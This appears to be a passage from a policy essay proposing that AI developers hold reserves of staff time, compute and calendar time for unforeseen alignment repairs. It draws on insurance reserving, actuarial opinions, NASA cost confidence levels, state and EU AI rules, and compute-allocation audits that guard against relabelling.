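An AI developer could publish the same figure. Suppose it estimates in December that its existing models will need 280 staff-weeks of repairs. A year later it has spent 190 staff-weeks on those models and expects to spend another 160. The new estimate of the total is 350, so the one-year development is +25%. If a manager had cut the original forecast to free engineers for a launch, the development figure would probably reveal the cut.

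Insurers also have to explain bad figures. In July 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, issued a draft of its latest advice, *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion*. Under the draft, regulators refuse to accept "reserve strengthening" or "adverse development" as an explanation for unusual changes, since both phrases only restate that the estimate rose. They want to know what happened at that company. An AI developer should likewise have to name the faults that took longer than expected.

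Outsiders do use these records. Insurance Insider US's *2024 Schedule P data shows the 'hard market' might not be all* (2025) used them to argue that insurers were "playing a game of chicken" with their reserves. But weak insurers still under-reserve, even though they have to publish their revisions and outsiders can see the practice. Publication may have made under-reserving rarer, but this is hard to check without a group of insurers that publish nothing.

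A developer with only three major faults a year would need several years of figures before they meant much.

### Getting someone to sign the estimate

Publishing forecasts exposes a low one only afterwards. Regulators require an actuary to sign an opinion on the insurer's reserves each year so that a low forecast can be challenged beforehand. The instructions in NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) require the insurer's board to appoint the actuary and notify the state insurance commissioner within five business days. The actuary must say whether the reserves make "a reasonable provision" for all unpaid claims, describe the company's particular risks, and state in dollars how large a shortfall would be material. The insurer keeps the supporting papers for seven years.

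An insurer that dislikes its actuary's opinion could look for a more agreeable actuary. NAIC describes a replacement procedure that makes this harder. The insurer must tell the commissioner about any disagreements with the former actuary from the previous 24 months, and the former actuary must state in writing whether that account is right. The commissioner receives both letters. New Hampshire's insurance rules require an actuary who can't form an opinion to refuse to issue one, and an actuary with an adverse opinion to give the reason.

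The signature leaves some room for optimism, because several amounts can be reasonable. In the hypothetical budget, a developer could defend 280 staff-weeks or 400, depending on how much confidence it wanted.

AI developers would also struggle to find someone qualified to sign. Actuaries have professional exams, shared standards and a disciplinary board, and nobody has created an equivalent for forecasting alignment faults. For now, the signer could confirm only that the fault log is complete, that the forecast follows from a stated method, and that nobody lowered it after choosing a launch date. This would still give the forecaster grounds to refuse a manager's request to lower the forecast.

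### A rule set for one developer

Suppose a developer adopts the hypothetical budget with cover for five major problems. It reserves 300 staff-weeks, 15% of the year's research compute and 10 weeks of calendar time for them, plus 100 staff-weeks for ordinary problems. It could protect the reserve with these rules:

1. Project leads hold the 100 staff-weeks for ordinary repairs. An executive with no responsibility for research or products holds everything else.
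2. A draw is valid if the fault was not on the risk list when the developer set the budget, and if an engineer outside the project confirms that it needs fixing. Late decisions, extra features and known running costs don't qualify. In an emergency, the executive releases a week's worth of resources immediately and checks the claim afterwards.
3. After every draw, the executive recalculates how many problems are still to come and refills the reserve to 90% confidence from the next quarterly allocation, before research teams receive their shares.
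4. If the reserve runs out, the launch date moves. The project may not refill the reserve by shortening tests. If another major fault appears, work on the affected model stops until the board approves a new plan.
5. The board receives the balance, the draws, the current forecast and any disagreement about it every quarter. Once a year the developer publishes each past forecast next to its latest estimate, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker.

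Few developers have described anyone who could hold the reserve. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

The refill rule matters most after a bad start. If two major problems appear by the end of April, when the developer expected one, the reserve can cover three more. With two still expected over the next eight months, the developer can be 86% confident that the reserve will be enough. The executive would therefore ask for another 60 staff-weeks, 3% of the year's research compute and two weeks. If the company can't provide them, the board should record that confidence has dropped to 86%. Similarly, NASA managers who can't fund a project at the 70% confidence level can approve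 a lower level and document it.

Stopping when the reserve runs out is the harshest rule and the one a board would be most tempted to waive. Under NASA's milder version, a project whose development costs exceed its baseline by 30% must get a new baseline, and Congress must also reauthorise projects above $250 million. A developer doesn't need Congress to reauthorise its work, so the nearest equivalent may be to require the board to publish any waiver.

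### What current law requires

A developer can abandon its own rules, as Anthropic did with its commitment to stop training. None of the main legal requirements described here for frontier developers sets an amount of compute, staff or time that they must keep in reserve.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A developer could make its reserve more binding by writing it into the framework, but it would have little legal incentive to do so, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a specific one.

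The fine is also small compared with the resources at stake. One major repair needs 3% of a year's research compute, which would be worth about $600 million at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute if half of that spending goes to research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These requirements cover disclosure and process. An auditor could check a reserve that a developer had promised, but the audit requirement doesn't oblige the developer to create one.

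The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to provide resources. In it, the European Commission (2025) asks signatories to give the people responsible for managing serious risks "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no amounts, and a company could meet the requirement with teams that have no spare capacity. The Commission also expects at least one executive who doesn't run research or product development to monitor risk management, so a signatory should already have someone who could hold a reserve.

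### A legal minimum for published safety research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a law that would require frontier developers to use minimum shares of their compute for serving outside customers and for safety research. If those minimums were 70% and 25%, for example, at most 5% would be left for improving capabilities.

A developer could try to meet the 25% minimum by calling capability research "safety". Regulators would find this hard to catch, because much research serves both purposes and the company knows far more about it than they do. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for the work while its rivals got the results for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than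 judging its purpose. Developers could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

If companies had to publish everything, they might avoid testing their real production code, which would make the research less useful. The proposal allows exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would expose a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would ensure that any capability advance was still published. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise once the system worked.

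This kind of law would secure a research budget, but it would not suit a reserve well, because chips kept idle until a fault appears produce nothing to publish. A developer could lend its reserved chips to published research and recall them when a fault appeared, but the repair might involve code that the developer wanted to keep private. The law would need a separate allowance for repairs, with auditors checking the fault log instead of a publication.

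### Checking what the chips did

Any rule about compute depends on knowing where the compute went. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors therefore need to check the company's account of the chips they can see and make sure it has no others.

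*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track and report its use of compute. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner or account, the type of chip and other details that depend on the work, such as the code or the model. It would convert the different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

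Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, though this is an estimate for a system nobody has yet run at full scale. In a post introducing the scheme, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

If the 6% error refers to a company's total compute, it is too large for checking a reserve. The hypothetical reserve was between 6% and 10.5% of total compute, so an error of that size could hide all of a 6% reserve. The scheme would be much better at detecting a company that claimed to spend 20% on capabilities and actually spent 60%.

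The categories would also need changing. Dean and Larsen count spare chips as idle, together with broken ones and new racks that the company hasn't switched on. Reserved chips on loan to researchers would appear as capability work. An auditor would probably learn more about the reserve from a separate line for chips that the company can recall, checked by an occasional surprise recall, than from the totals.

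### Rivals, relabelling and fixed percentages

Developers will object that locking up resources helps their rivals. The loss from reserving compute depends on who gives it up. In Gan's model, a developer that takes the chips from customers still reaches new capabilities on the same dates, though a real company could lose some of those customers. With calendar time, a developer that doesn't need its ten weeks can launch early. If a fault does use them up, the developer would otherwise have had to launch late without warning or launch with the fault.

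The United States seems to have some room to hold back. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted completely. But this national lead doesn't help a company whose closest rival is American and only a few weeks behind. That company has good reason to want the same rule for everyone, or at least verified disclosures of whether its rivals are holding back too.

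Relabelling is a more serious problem for a reserve than for a research budget, because a repair is urgent and often secret. Random checks would help. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capability projects, which the company would select at random in proportion to their compute. The sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if 10% of the non-capability compute were mislabelled, but only a 45% chance if 2% were, and a reader would still have to recognise the project from its description. However, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against accounting rules that discourage responsible risk management, which could happen if every repair brought an investigation.

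A fixed percentage may also become the most that anyone sets aside. Defence contractors' reserves were small even for development work, which somewhat supports this worry. The AI Futures Project would adjust its minimums as measured capabilities changed. It concedes that a constant share of compute slows progress mostly at lower capability levels, when extra time is worth less.

The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and shifting resources away from that research only after a company crosses a threshold. This avoids committing to a permanent percentage, but it works only for dangers that someone can describe in advance.

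A developer could fix the confidence level for its reserve against unidentified problems and adjust the reserve's size as problems are logged. Suppose it starts the year thinking that the annual average is equally likely to be one, three or five major problems, and three appear by the end of March. An average of five is now the most likely, at 73%. To keep 90% confidence for the remaining nine months, the developer needs to cover six more problems, even though its original reserve covered only five for the whole year.
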